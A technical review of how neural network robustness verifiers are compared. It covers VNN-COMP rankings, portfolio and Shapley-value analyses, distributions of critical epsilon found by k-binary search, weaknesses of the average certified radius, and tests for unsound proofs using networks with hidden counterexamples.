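| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 317 |

SobolBox returned "verified" 1,122 times without proving the result. It searches for violations by sampling and returns "verified" if its estimated output range contains none. Its developer describes these results as unsound.

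NNV and nnenum change places between the two rankings because of cifar100. NNV answered "verified" on 190 of the 200 instances and got the top score of 100. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers contradicted a counterexample. In the main ranking, NNV and α,β-CROWN both earned points for these instances. The alternative ranking counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, which cut its points from 1,900 to −1,140 and its score from 100 to zero. Part of NNV uses a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the errors, although Kaulen and colleagues don't say which method it used here.

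NNV places above nnenum in the main ranking, although it solved far fewer instances (1,101 against 1,596). NNV competed on 15 benchmarks and nnenum on 11, so a verifier that supports many kinds of network can rank above one that solves more instances on fewer benchmarks.

Scores on individual benchmarks show where the tools differ. These are from the main ranking, and a dash means that the tool has no result:

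| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu (aircraft collisions) | 186 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 59.1 | 100 | 78.5 |
| collins (aircraft maintenance) | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54.8 |
| safenlp (sentences) | 1,080 | 100 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 32.2 | 90.4 | 64.4 |
| cora (images) | 180 | 100 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 15.0 | – |
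| cifar100 (images) | 200 | 67.9 | 27.4 | 45.3 | 5.3 | 100 | – | – |
| tinyimagenet (images) | 200 | 100 | 78.9 | 58.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | – | – |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 100 | 61.9 | 20.6 | – | 8.8 | 11.3 | 55.2 |

Six tools solved every collins instance, so the benchmark no longer separates them. The gaps were much wider on the larger image networks. CORA was close to the leaders on the cora benchmark but solved only five of the 200 tinyimagenet instances, all by finding counterexamples.

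α,β-CROWN clearly won, since it came first or joint first on all 16 benchmarks in the alternative ranking. The size of its lead is less informative. Its team proposed four of the benchmarks (nn4sys jointly with another university, cifar100, tinyimagenet and a test of soundness), and these account for 219 of the 240 points between it and NeuralSAT. On the other 12 benchmarks together, the lead is 21 points out of 1,200, so the two tools might have looked nearly equal with a different set of benchmarks. This isn't evidence of unfairness, because teams naturally propose problems that their own tools were built to solve, and a better tool can pull ahead on hard benchmarks.

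The participants also vote on which benchmarks count towards the overall score. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants enter the regular track, which determines that score, and the rest go into a separate extended track. Teams know the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to each one. NNV's developers say they tailor its method to the benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say their tool needs no tuning. The scores therefore show how well a tool performs when its developers set it up, and an ordinary user may get worse results.

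### The 2026 edition in Lisbon

The seventh edition took place in Lisbon, where the organisers presented the results on July 24, 2026. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. CORA came sixth, nnenum 11th and SobolBox 12th. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, with 3,373 instances, so a tool's 2026 rank isn't directly comparable with its 2025 rank.

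Two researchers at Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, created the new verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. It reached second place without a fundamentally new kind of relaxation, which suggests that much of the score depends on good engineering.

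Another new entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then tries CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if neither gives a proof. It has no branch and bound and ran without a GPU, yet it came ninth, ahead of four other tools. Attempting every benchmark helped, since nnenum entered only 12. SuperSimple is also useful for judging the benchmarks, because a benchmark on which it solves nearly every instance reveals little about more advanced tools.

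The points for each answer stayed the same, but the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region. If the network's output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and can refute another tool's "verified" answer. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points but can't refute anything, so two contradictory answers can both score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because even the reference computation has rounding errors.

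The competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a file format for properties. It can express relations between two networks, or between two runs of the same network, so future benchmarks may include more properties other than local robustness.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 regular track help distinguish a network's robustness from a verifier's performance. The first, relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that more of its neurons are unstable but its outputs stay the same for every input. The minimum adversarial distortion therefore doesn't change, and any extra failures are due entirely to the verifier. In 2025, when relusplitter was in the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 instances and PyRAT solved 77.

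The second benchmark uses networks that are still hard to verify after certified training. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the tool verified 66.04% of images on one network and timed out on 6.58%. On a wider network, it verified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If all the images that timed out were robust, the robust shares would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower verified accuracy.

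### Eight verifiers with default settings

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports a study that evaluates verifiers from the perspective of a user rather than a developer. König and colleagues first published the study in 2024. It covers 79 public networks, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each network. Eight complete verifiers ran with their default settings and a time limit of one hour per image. Five used a single CPU core, and three used a GPU. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

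The main comparison uses an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.012, about 3/255. For each dataset, the table shows how many of the 2,500 instances each tool solved on the ReLU networks without pooling layers.

| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
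| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |

BaDNB was the weakest GPU tool on MNIST and the strongest on CIFAR-10. It did poorly on MNIST mainly because it failed on many of those networks with unsupported structures or unexplained errors. Similar errors, rather than timeouts, caused most of the CPU tools' failures on CIFAR-10. König ran the CPU tools through DNNV, which converts networks into each tool's input format, and notes that the standalone versions might avoid some of these errors. For someone who needs an answer, an error is as bad as a loose bound, but it is not evidence about the quality of the underlying method.

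As in the competition, "solved" includes counterexamples. On CIFAR-10, 2,262 of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU tool solved were counterexamples, so the CIFAR-10 column mostly measures how well the tools find them. On a CIFAR-10 network with pooling layers, MN-BaB found 64 counterexamples in an average of 0.008 seconds, which suggests that the network misclassified the unperturbed images and no search was needed.

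Verifiers can rank quite differently when only proofs are counted. Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 instances and nnenum only 76, but nnenum proved 26 images robust and Neurify proved 20. With the same images in the denominator, nnenum would have the higher verified robustness ratio.

The GPU tools had a hardware advantage, so König also compared the tools at equal cost. At cloud prices, the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as the CPU machine, so the GPU tools got about 77 seconds per image instead of an hour. The shorter limit barely affected α,β-CROWN, whose MNIST total fell from 2,247 to 2,245. On sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, however, the CPU tool VeriNet solved 581 of 600 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 306. The best tool therefore depends on the type of network, even at equal cost.

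### What a tool adds to the others

Neither the average certified lower bound nor the verified robustness ratio shows whether two tools succeed on the same images. If two tools each verify 50% of images, running both could verify between 50% and 100% of them. König therefore measures what each tool adds to a portfolio, a group of tools that all try every instance.

Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the group V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is

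s(V) − s(V without v)

which is the number of instances that only v solves. This measure can make useful tools look worthless. Suppose A and B solve the same eight instances and C solves one other. The marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 1, because A and B can each replace the other, although a portfolio without either would be very poor.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by considering every order in which the tools could join the group. It is the average number of new instances v adds when it joins. In the example, A adds eight instances if it joins before B and none if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 4. B's is also 4, and C's is 1. For this kind of score, the Shapley value can be calculated more simply by giving each solved instance one point and dividing it equally among the tools that solve it.

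On the MNIST networks in the table, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but its marginal contribution among the GPU tools was zero because BaDNB or MN-BaB also solved each of them. It still had the highest Shapley value, at 966, compared with 903 for MN-BaB and 440 for BaDNB. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 250 instances that neither of the other two did.

König concludes that the leading tools strongly complement each other and that no single one represents the state of the art. The second point is well supported, since the best tool changes with the dataset and the type of network. The word "strongly" seems too generous for results within a single group of networks:

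| Networks and tools | Best single tool | All tools together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CPU | 1,799 | 1,913 | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CPU | 915 | 972 | 6.2% |
| MNIST, GPU | 2,247 | 2,308 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, GPU | 2,332 | 2,364 | 1.4% |

Relative figures can make these small contributions look large. On MNIST, Neurify has the largest relative marginal contribution among the CPU tools, 0.25, but this is a quarter of a small total and amounts to 26 of 2,500 instances. A portfolio can still be worthwhile when it needs no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet solved 963 instances with half an hour each, while Neurify alone solved 915 in an hour.

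The verifiers' marginal contributions also depend on ε. König repeated the experiments at eight other values between 0.004 and 0.04. Marabou did poorly on MNIST at small values but matched or beat most of the other CPU tools at large ones. Over all nine values, Marabou alone solved 784 instances and VeriNet alone solved 411, although VeriNet solved far more in total. At ε = 0.012, Marabou's marginal contribution was only 20, so a study at that value alone would have missed most of what it adds. The results at the nine values could also give a rough certified lower bound for each image, but König reports only the numbers of instances solved.

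In the same analysis of the 2022 competition, by contrast, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances of any GPU tool in every category. The other two were MN-BaB and VeriNet, which competed as a GPU tool. Every instance that either of them solved was also solved by at least one other GPU tool, though VeriNet solved a few that α,β-CROWN missed. On convolutional and residual networks, Marabou, a CPU tool, solved only 122 instances against α,β-CROWN's 312, but no other tool solved 36 of those 122.

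König thinks the size and variety of the benchmarks most likely explain the difference, as the competition used 17 networks for local robustness and the study used 79. Tuning probably matters too, because developers who see the benchmarks in advance can fix the errors that stopped their tools in König's experiments, which leaves fewer instances that only one tool can solve.

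## Measurements of the whole distribution of robustness

A verified robustness ratio is one point on the curve that gives the fraction of inputs verified as robust at each ε, and the average certified lower bound is the area under that curve. Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the whole curve. Their 2025 study estimates the critical ε of every input in a sample and presents the distribution of these values. Since critical ε is a property of the network, the choice of verifier affects the results only where the verifier fails to finish.

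### What a single ratio leaves out

Bosman and colleagues make three objections to robust accuracy at a fixed ε. Someone has to choose ε in advance, perhaps without knowing what size of perturbation matters. Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much change an individual input tolerates, because an input that fails just above ε counts the same as one that tolerates ten times as much. Finally, two networks with equal robust accuracy can differ widely in how much change their inputs tolerate.

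Their own data illustrate the third objection. At ε = 0.005, two of their MNIST networks, relu_6_100 and net_256x2, are robust on every training image in the sample that they classify correctly. But the average critical ε is 0.065 on the first and 0.037 on the second. The choice of ε can even reverse a ranking, as it does for these two networks:

| Training images | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
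| Robust at ε = 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Robust at ε = 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Average critical ε | 0.042 | 0.073 |

König's main comparison used ε = 0.012, where the network `net` looks better than `relu_4_1024`. The average favours `relu_4_1024` but doesn't show that this network fails on 7% of images at ε = 0.012. So the second and third objections also apply to the average, but the first doesn't.

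All three have less force when the application sets ε, as a camera's known noise level does.

### k-binary search

Bosman and colleagues look for each critical ε on a grid of 200 values: 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.399. An ordinary binary search runs one query at a time, so a slow query holds up the whole search. If it times out, the search also doesn't know which half of the range to keep. They therefore use k-binary search, adapted from work by Cicalese and colleagues on searching with delayed and missing answers:

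1. Divide the remaining range into k + 1 roughly equal parts and start a query at each of the k dividing points.
2. If a query returns "verified", cancel all running queries at smaller ε, because the proof covers them too.
3. If a query returns "violated", cancel all running queries at larger ε, because the counterexample also lies in those larger balls.
4. Start new queries in the range that remains, and stop when a verified value and a violated value are neighbours on the grid.

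Here is a search with k = 2 for an image that is robust at 0.051 and has a counterexample at 0.053:

| Running queries | First answer | Cancelled | Values still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 and 0.267 | violated at 0.135 | 0.267 | 0.001 to 0.133 |
| 0.045 and 0.089 | verified at 0.045 | none | 0.047 to 0.133 |
| 0.067 and 0.089 | violated at 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.047 to 0.065 |
| 0.053 and 0.059 | violated at 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.047 to 0.051 |
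| 0.049 and 0.051 | verified at 0.051 | 0.049 | none |

In the second row, the proof at 0.045 doesn't settle the query at 0.089, so that query keeps running and the free processor starts a new one halfway between the two. The search starts nine queries, cancels four and needs five answers. An ordinary binary search on this grid can need eight answers in sequence.

If the query at 0.053 had timed out and the next value, 0.055, had given a counterexample, the recorded critical ε would still be 0.051, since the method records the largest value it has proved. But the verification gap would be 0.004 instead of 0.002.

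### The cost of a distribution

The table shows averages per training image for the 12 MNIST networks in the main experiment.

| | Queries | Processor time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (ordinary binary search) | 12.7 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| k = 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| k = 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| k = 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

Running two queries at once cuts the waiting time by 31% but uses 25% more processor time. Waiting times rise again at k = 16, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory.

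The total number of queries overstates how many ordinary binary search (k = 1) needs. With k = 1, 5,643 of the 14,547 queries ran out of memory, compared with 131 of 13,516 with k = 2. This is odd, since a query that runs alone should have more memory. Excluding those failures, ordinary binary search used about 7.8 queries per image, close to the theoretical maximum of eight, so the advantage of k = 2 is the shorter wait.

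Measuring a distribution takes about 12 times as many queries as measuring the ratio at one fixed ε. With k = 2, the 12 networks, all small, took 8,132 hours of processor time, almost a year on a single core. However, about 12 queries per image give the ratio at all 200 values of ε, whereas separate runs at nine values take nine queries per image and give only nine ratios. The processor time may also fall. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, addresses complete verification of many inputs' ε-balls together.

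### Twelve MNIST networks

The main experiment covers 12 fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training, all of which also appear in König's study. For each network, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and left out those the network misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. They used a complete branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of one hour per query.

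Every search produced a critical ε, but in 61 of them a timeout, a memory failure or another error left a gap wider than one grid step. These cases were unevenly spread across the networks. On relu_4_1024, the largest, about 19% of searches ended this way, though the average gap there was only 0.003. For these 12 networks, the measured distributions are about as good as the grid allows.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves, found no significant difference between training and test images on any network. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the distribution on training data is enough to judge a network's overall robustness. That seems too strong, because with about 100 images in each set, the test detects a difference only if that distance is at least about 19 percentage points.

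Average critical ε was higher on the training images than on the test images for ten of the 12 networks, by as much as 11%, and equal to three decimal places for the other two. Separate tests can miss this pattern. Either the networks are slightly more robust on images they were trained on, or the 100 training images happen to be a little easier than the 100 test images. Since all 12 networks share the same images, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

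A list of critical ε values also allows comparisons image by image. The rank correlation between two networks would be 1 if they ranked the images identically by fragility, but it averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and was only 0.13 for net and relu_4_1024 on test images. How fragile an image is therefore depends a good deal on the network. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the distributions for different digits in most cases, so a curve for the whole test set can hide a class on which the network is much less robust.

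### Log-normal or normal?

If robustness distributions always had the same known shape, a modest number of searches would be enough to estimate the whole distribution. Bosman and colleagues report that the distributions for 11 of their 12 networks are consistent with a log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has a long right tail, so a few images are far more robust than the rest.

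Here "consistent" means that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test didn't reject a log-normal at the 5% level. With 100 images, the standard test rejects a curve only if it differs from the data by at least about 14 percentage points at some ε. If the curve was fitted to the same images, as seems likely, the test is even less likely to reject it.

In an appendix, Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further training images on five of the networks. At that sample size, the test's threshold is about 7 points, and the log-normal no longer passed. They say the test becomes overly conservative for large samples, especially with discrete data. Rounding every value down to a grid adds some artificial error, but a larger sample mainly lets the test detect smaller deviations, so the log-normal is probably a fair approximation and not the exact shape.

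They also say that their finding contradicts *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reported normal distributions. An earlier version, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), describes the experiments. Liu and colleagues wanted to catch adversarial examples while a network is in use, by rejecting inputs with suspiciously small certified radii. An attacker who knew this could look for adversarial examples with large radii, so they asked whether the radii of valid inputs follow a particular distribution, which would be harder to imitate.

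They trained 34 networks and ran a binary search with an incomplete verifier on 100 correctly classified images for each. They report that the radii passed a test of normality on 25 networks and failed on nine. But their stated threshold is a p-value of 0.05, and their table has 12 p-values below that, nine of which are below 0.01. By that threshold, the radii passed on 22 networks.

The two groups measured different things. The radii from an incomplete verifier are certified lower bounds, which can be smaller than the exact radii. Liu and colleagues also computed nearly exact radii on one small network, where the nonzero lower bounds were between 44% and 100% of those values. If the shortfall tends to be largest on the most robust images, it shortens the right tail and could make a log-normal distribution look more like a normal one. This is only a guess, and the one network with both kinds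 of radius doesn't help test it, because neither kind passed the normality test.

A normal distribution can't be exactly right, because it allows negative distances. For the network nn in the study by Bosman and colleagues, with a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022, it would put about 9% of images below zero. But 100 images are often too few to distinguish the two shapes over a limited range, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems.

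The shape of the distribution matters for the robustness margin, a newer measure that Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose in *Robustness Margin*. It is the largest ε at which all but a chosen share of correctly classified inputs, such as 5%, remain robust. The user chooses the share and reads the corresponding ε off the same curve, instead of choosing ε first. This still requires choosing a number in advance, but Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that practitioners are more used to setting an acceptable failure rate than a perturbation size.

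With 100 images and a 5% failure rate, a 95% confidence interval that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape runs from the second-smallest critical ε to the 11th-smallest. In tests on three MNIST networks, it took at least 200 images to determine reliably which of two networks had the larger margin with this method, and about 100 with a method that assumes a log-normal distribution. The log-normal estimates were compatible with a reference value from 850 images even for net_256x4, which had failed the log-normal test. The approximation may therefore be good enough for this purpose, at least on networks like these.

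Sampling can also give guarantees without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) gives lower bounds on the robustness of new inputs. These bounds hold with high probability and depend on the network's confidence in its prediction.

### Larger networks and the verification gap

Bosman and colleagues then studied convolutional networks, networks trained on adversarial examples, and two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). For most of this work they used α,β-CROWN on GPUs. They went back to ordinary binary search because they couldn't reliably cancel queries on their GPU machines. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the grid step was 1/255, or about 0.0039.

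The table shows results on test images. The last column covers only the images for which at least one query gave an answer.

| Network | Training | Searches with a widened gap | No query answered | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convMedG | Ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| GTSRB, 7×1024 | Ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, 7×1024 | Adversarial | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
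| GTSRB, cnn_deep_game | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | Adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

Verification is hardest near the critical ε. At a small ε, few neurons are unstable and the proof is quick, while at a large ε the tool soon finds a counterexample. In between, the tool may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases, and a binary search runs most of its queries there.

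When queries fail, the search gives two curves. The first shows the largest ε proved safe for each image, and the second shows the smallest ε with a known counterexample. The true distribution lies between them, and the area between them is the average gap. On relu_4_1024 the two curves nearly coincide. On the adversarially trained 7×1024 network for GTSRB, the average proved ε is 0.015 and the average gap is 0.029, so the average critical ε is between 0.015 and 0.044. With ordinary training, the range is 0.007 to 0.017. Adversarial training doubled the average ε that the tool could prove, but because the ranges overlap, we can't quite conclude that it raised the true average.

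On the convolutional GTSRB networks, the proved ε was generally zero. The gap is then the distance to the nearest counterexample found, and the distribution contains no proof of robustness. A small average gap can also mislead, because the average leaves out images with no answer. On the adversarially trained conv_big network, 47% of the images had no answer and another 51% had a widened gap, so only about 2% of the searches ended as intended.

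Bosman and colleagues conclude that complete verification is too computationally demanding for these datasets. Judging by their logs, there were two separate problems. On the fully connected GTSRB networks, 3,648 queries timed out and none ended in an error, so the verifier was too slow. On the convolutional ones, no query timed out, but thousands ended in errors, and the average query lasted less than half a minute. Memory was probably the main obstacle there, since each GPU had 11 gigabytes. Newer hardware might therefore narrow these gaps without any improvement in the verifier.

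Even on the small network nn, adversarial training raised the number of timeouts from three to 209 with one method and to 178 with another. It also changed the shape of the distribution. The two fully connected MNIST architectures mostly failed the log-normal test afterwards, although their average gaps were still only 0.003. On networks with wide gaps, a test of the shape means little, because the lower curve partly reflects where the verifier stopped.

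### How an average can reward neglect of hard inputs

Randomized smoothing, a separate line of research, gives another reason to look at the whole curve. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the label that the network assigns most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, the smoothed classifier provably returns the same label for all changes to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) in the ℓ2 norm, where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

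Researchers often compare such classifiers by their average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this is a mistake. The radius grows steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising p from zero to 0.76. Developers can therefore increase the average most by working on images that are already easy.

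Sun and colleagues prove that even a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large average radius. Take two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same label, so it is right on half the images and p is 1. The other is right on every image, with p = 0.9. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate uses a cautious estimate from a number of noisy samples, and the averages depend on that number:

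| Noisy samples | Always the same label | p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice. With the usual 100,000 samples, the useless classifier scores about 1.9, and the good one can't exceed 1.28.

Real training methods show a milder form of the same effect. To demonstrate it, Sun and colleagues built a method that deliberately concentrates on easy images. Part of the way through training it discards the hard images, and it then samples images with large radii more often. It also shifts the noise towards cases that the network gets wrong. On CIFAR-10 it achieved the highest average of all the methods they compared. These are the results at σ = 0.5, where CAT-RS was the best of the earlier methods:

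| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average is 9.4 percentage points less accurate than plain Gaussian training, but it provides much more protection at large radii. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. Still, for someone who cares about changes of up to 0.25, the method with the lowest average is the better choice.

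Only part of this argument applies to verifiers. Sun and colleagues compare networks under one certification procedure, whereas a comparison of verifiers runs different procedures on the same network. A verifier can't retrain the network to neglect hard images, and a sound one can't certify more than the minimum adversarial distortion of each image, so no verifier is equivalent to the classifier that ignores its input. The steep growth near p = 1 is also specific to smoothing.

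As with the classifiers, one tool can have a higher average than another even if it certifies less on the fragile images. The ranking of two tools can also change with the time limit, much as the ranking of the two classifiers changed with the number of noisy samples.

For smoothing, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p, and calling one model better across certification settings only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with p above that threshold. The same rule would be easy to apply to verifiers, because developers who report an average certified lower bound have already computed the bound for every image and could publish the full list.

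## Tests of whether certified numbers are true

Loose bounds lower a verifier's score on both measures, but wrongly returning "verified" raises it, because a false proof counts the same as a real one.

Suppose five images all have a minimum adversarial distortion of 0.06. Tool A certifies 0.04 on each and Tool B certifies 0.03, so A has the higher average. Now suppose a bug affects B on one image. The binary search for that image runs from 0 to 0.4 and starts at 0.2, where B wrongly returns "verified". The search then tests only larger values, so B records at least 0.2 even if every later answer is correct. This one false proof raises B's average from 0.03 to at least 0.064, above A's 0.04.

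The verified robustness ratio is harder to distort, since one false proof among 100 images adds only one percentage point. But some published leads are no bigger than that. Where clipping improved on BICCOS, it verified only one or two more images per network.

An attack can expose a false proof by finding a counterexample inside the certified ball, and the competition's 150-point penalty relies on this. If no attack succeeds, the false proof can't be distinguished from a real success on a hard image. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the 2023 competition. On a benchmark of vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), no participant found a counterexample, and the tool Marabou verified 100% of the instances. Its proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

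### Estimates, probabilistic certificates and proofs

Some numbers that papers report as robustness are estimates, not proven bounds. One is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. If the margin at x is g and changes by at most L per unit of distance anywhere in the ball, then no change to x smaller than g/L can bring the margin to zero. CLEVER estimates L by sampling batches of random points in the ball, keeping the steepest slope of the margin from each batch, and using extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to estimate the largest slope that further sampling could find. With a margin of 2 and an estimated L of 10, the score is 0.2, but if the true L is 40, the guaranteed distance is only 0.05.

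Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that CLEVER, which estimates robustness from sampled slopes, fails to provide a lower bound, and that gradient masking makes it overestimate robustness. Gradient masking occurs when a network's slopes are a poor guide to how its output changes over longer distances. For example, a network might begin by rounding every pixel to one of 256 levels. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, so the sampled slopes are zero and the score is as high as the method allows, even if moving one pixel by one level changes the label. Weng and colleagues responded with an extension that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing slopes. This helps if the user knows where the masking occurs, but the score is still an estimate.

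*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) proposes PT-LiRPA, whose certificates hold with a stated confidence. PT-LiRPA works like other verifiers based on linear bounds, except that it estimates the range of each hidden neuron by sampling. These ranges are narrower than computed ones, so the lines that bound each activation function fit more closely and the certified ε grows. However, the lines can be wrong for values outside the sampled range. DualApp also samples, but only to choose among lines that are valid on the whole computed range.

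The guarantee starts from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With probability ψ, at most a fraction 1 − R of further random points will fall outside the range of the first n samples. For one end of the range, this requires Rⁿ ≤ 1 − ψ, so 459 samples are enough when R and ψ are both 0.99. But up to 1% of the ball may still give values beyond that limit by any amount. Marzari and colleagues therefore add two theorems, based on extreme value theory, about the distance between the sampled minimum and the true one. They conclude that each sampled range represents, with high probability, the neuron's actual range over the ball.

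This last step has to make up a large difference. If a neuron adds up all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the sum can rise by 784ε over the ball, but the highest of 459 random samples will typically be only about 50ε above the value at the centre, because random changes mostly cancel. No samples come from the rest of the range, so any statement about that part depends on assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

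At a confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA's certified ε was up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those of two earlier probabilistic methods, PROVEN and randomized smoothing. It was up to 3.62 times as large as those of worst-case verifiers. This last ratio reflects both a tighter calculation and a weaker guarantee, and Marzari and colleagues say they don't intend a contest between probabilistic and provable methods. If each of 100 certificates has a 1% chance of being wrong, on average one will be false.

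They argue that this risk is acceptable because a worst-case verifier rejects a whole ball over a single bad point, however unlikely that point is. This argument is reasonable when the changes are random noise, but an attacker will look for that point.

Deterministic verifiers such as CROWN and the mixed-integer tools are meant to produce proofs that hold for every input in the ball. The mathematics supports this, but the program may contain bugs, and the computer rounds numbers.

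### Networks with hidden counterexamples

To look for bugs in verifiers, Zhou and colleagues built networks with known counterexamples that attacks don't find. If a verifier returns "verified" on one of these instances, its proof is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues train each network on 20 random inputs with two possible labels. For ten of these inputs, they choose a point near a corner of the ball around the input and assign it the wrong label. They train the network to give the wrong label at that point by only a small margin, because a larger margin would make the point easier for attacks to find. They also use adversarial training on all 20 inputs to remove other counterexamples. These two aims conflict, and training against one attack tends to undo the protection against earlier ones, so they train against the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only the latest attack,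 none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tested.

After training, the researchers ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded a planted counterexample if any attack found a counterexample in the same perturbation ball, which left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 small networks. Each network also has ten ordinary inputs, so developers can't assume that "violated" is always the right answer.

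Three of the four verifiers returned false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned ten when using one of their two ways of splitting problems into cases, and the 2023 version of Marabou returned 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned none, but neither supports the transformer networks on which the older Marabou made most of its errors.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. The library treated the step from one patch to the next as equal to the patch's width, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers have fixed the bug. Because the two tools share code, their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between independent programs would be. Marabou's developers suspect a problem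 in its interaction with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

The ordinary inputs show how such bugs affect a comparison. This table gives the share of them that each tool verified, averaged over networks of the same type. An asterisk marks results that are probably unsound, and a dash means the tool doesn't support the network.

| Network type | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
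|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, ReLU | 45% | 47.5% | 25% | 7.5% | 45% |
| Average pooling | 75%* | 75%* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tanh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50%* | 0% |
| Vision transformer | 0% | 0% | – | 100%* | – |

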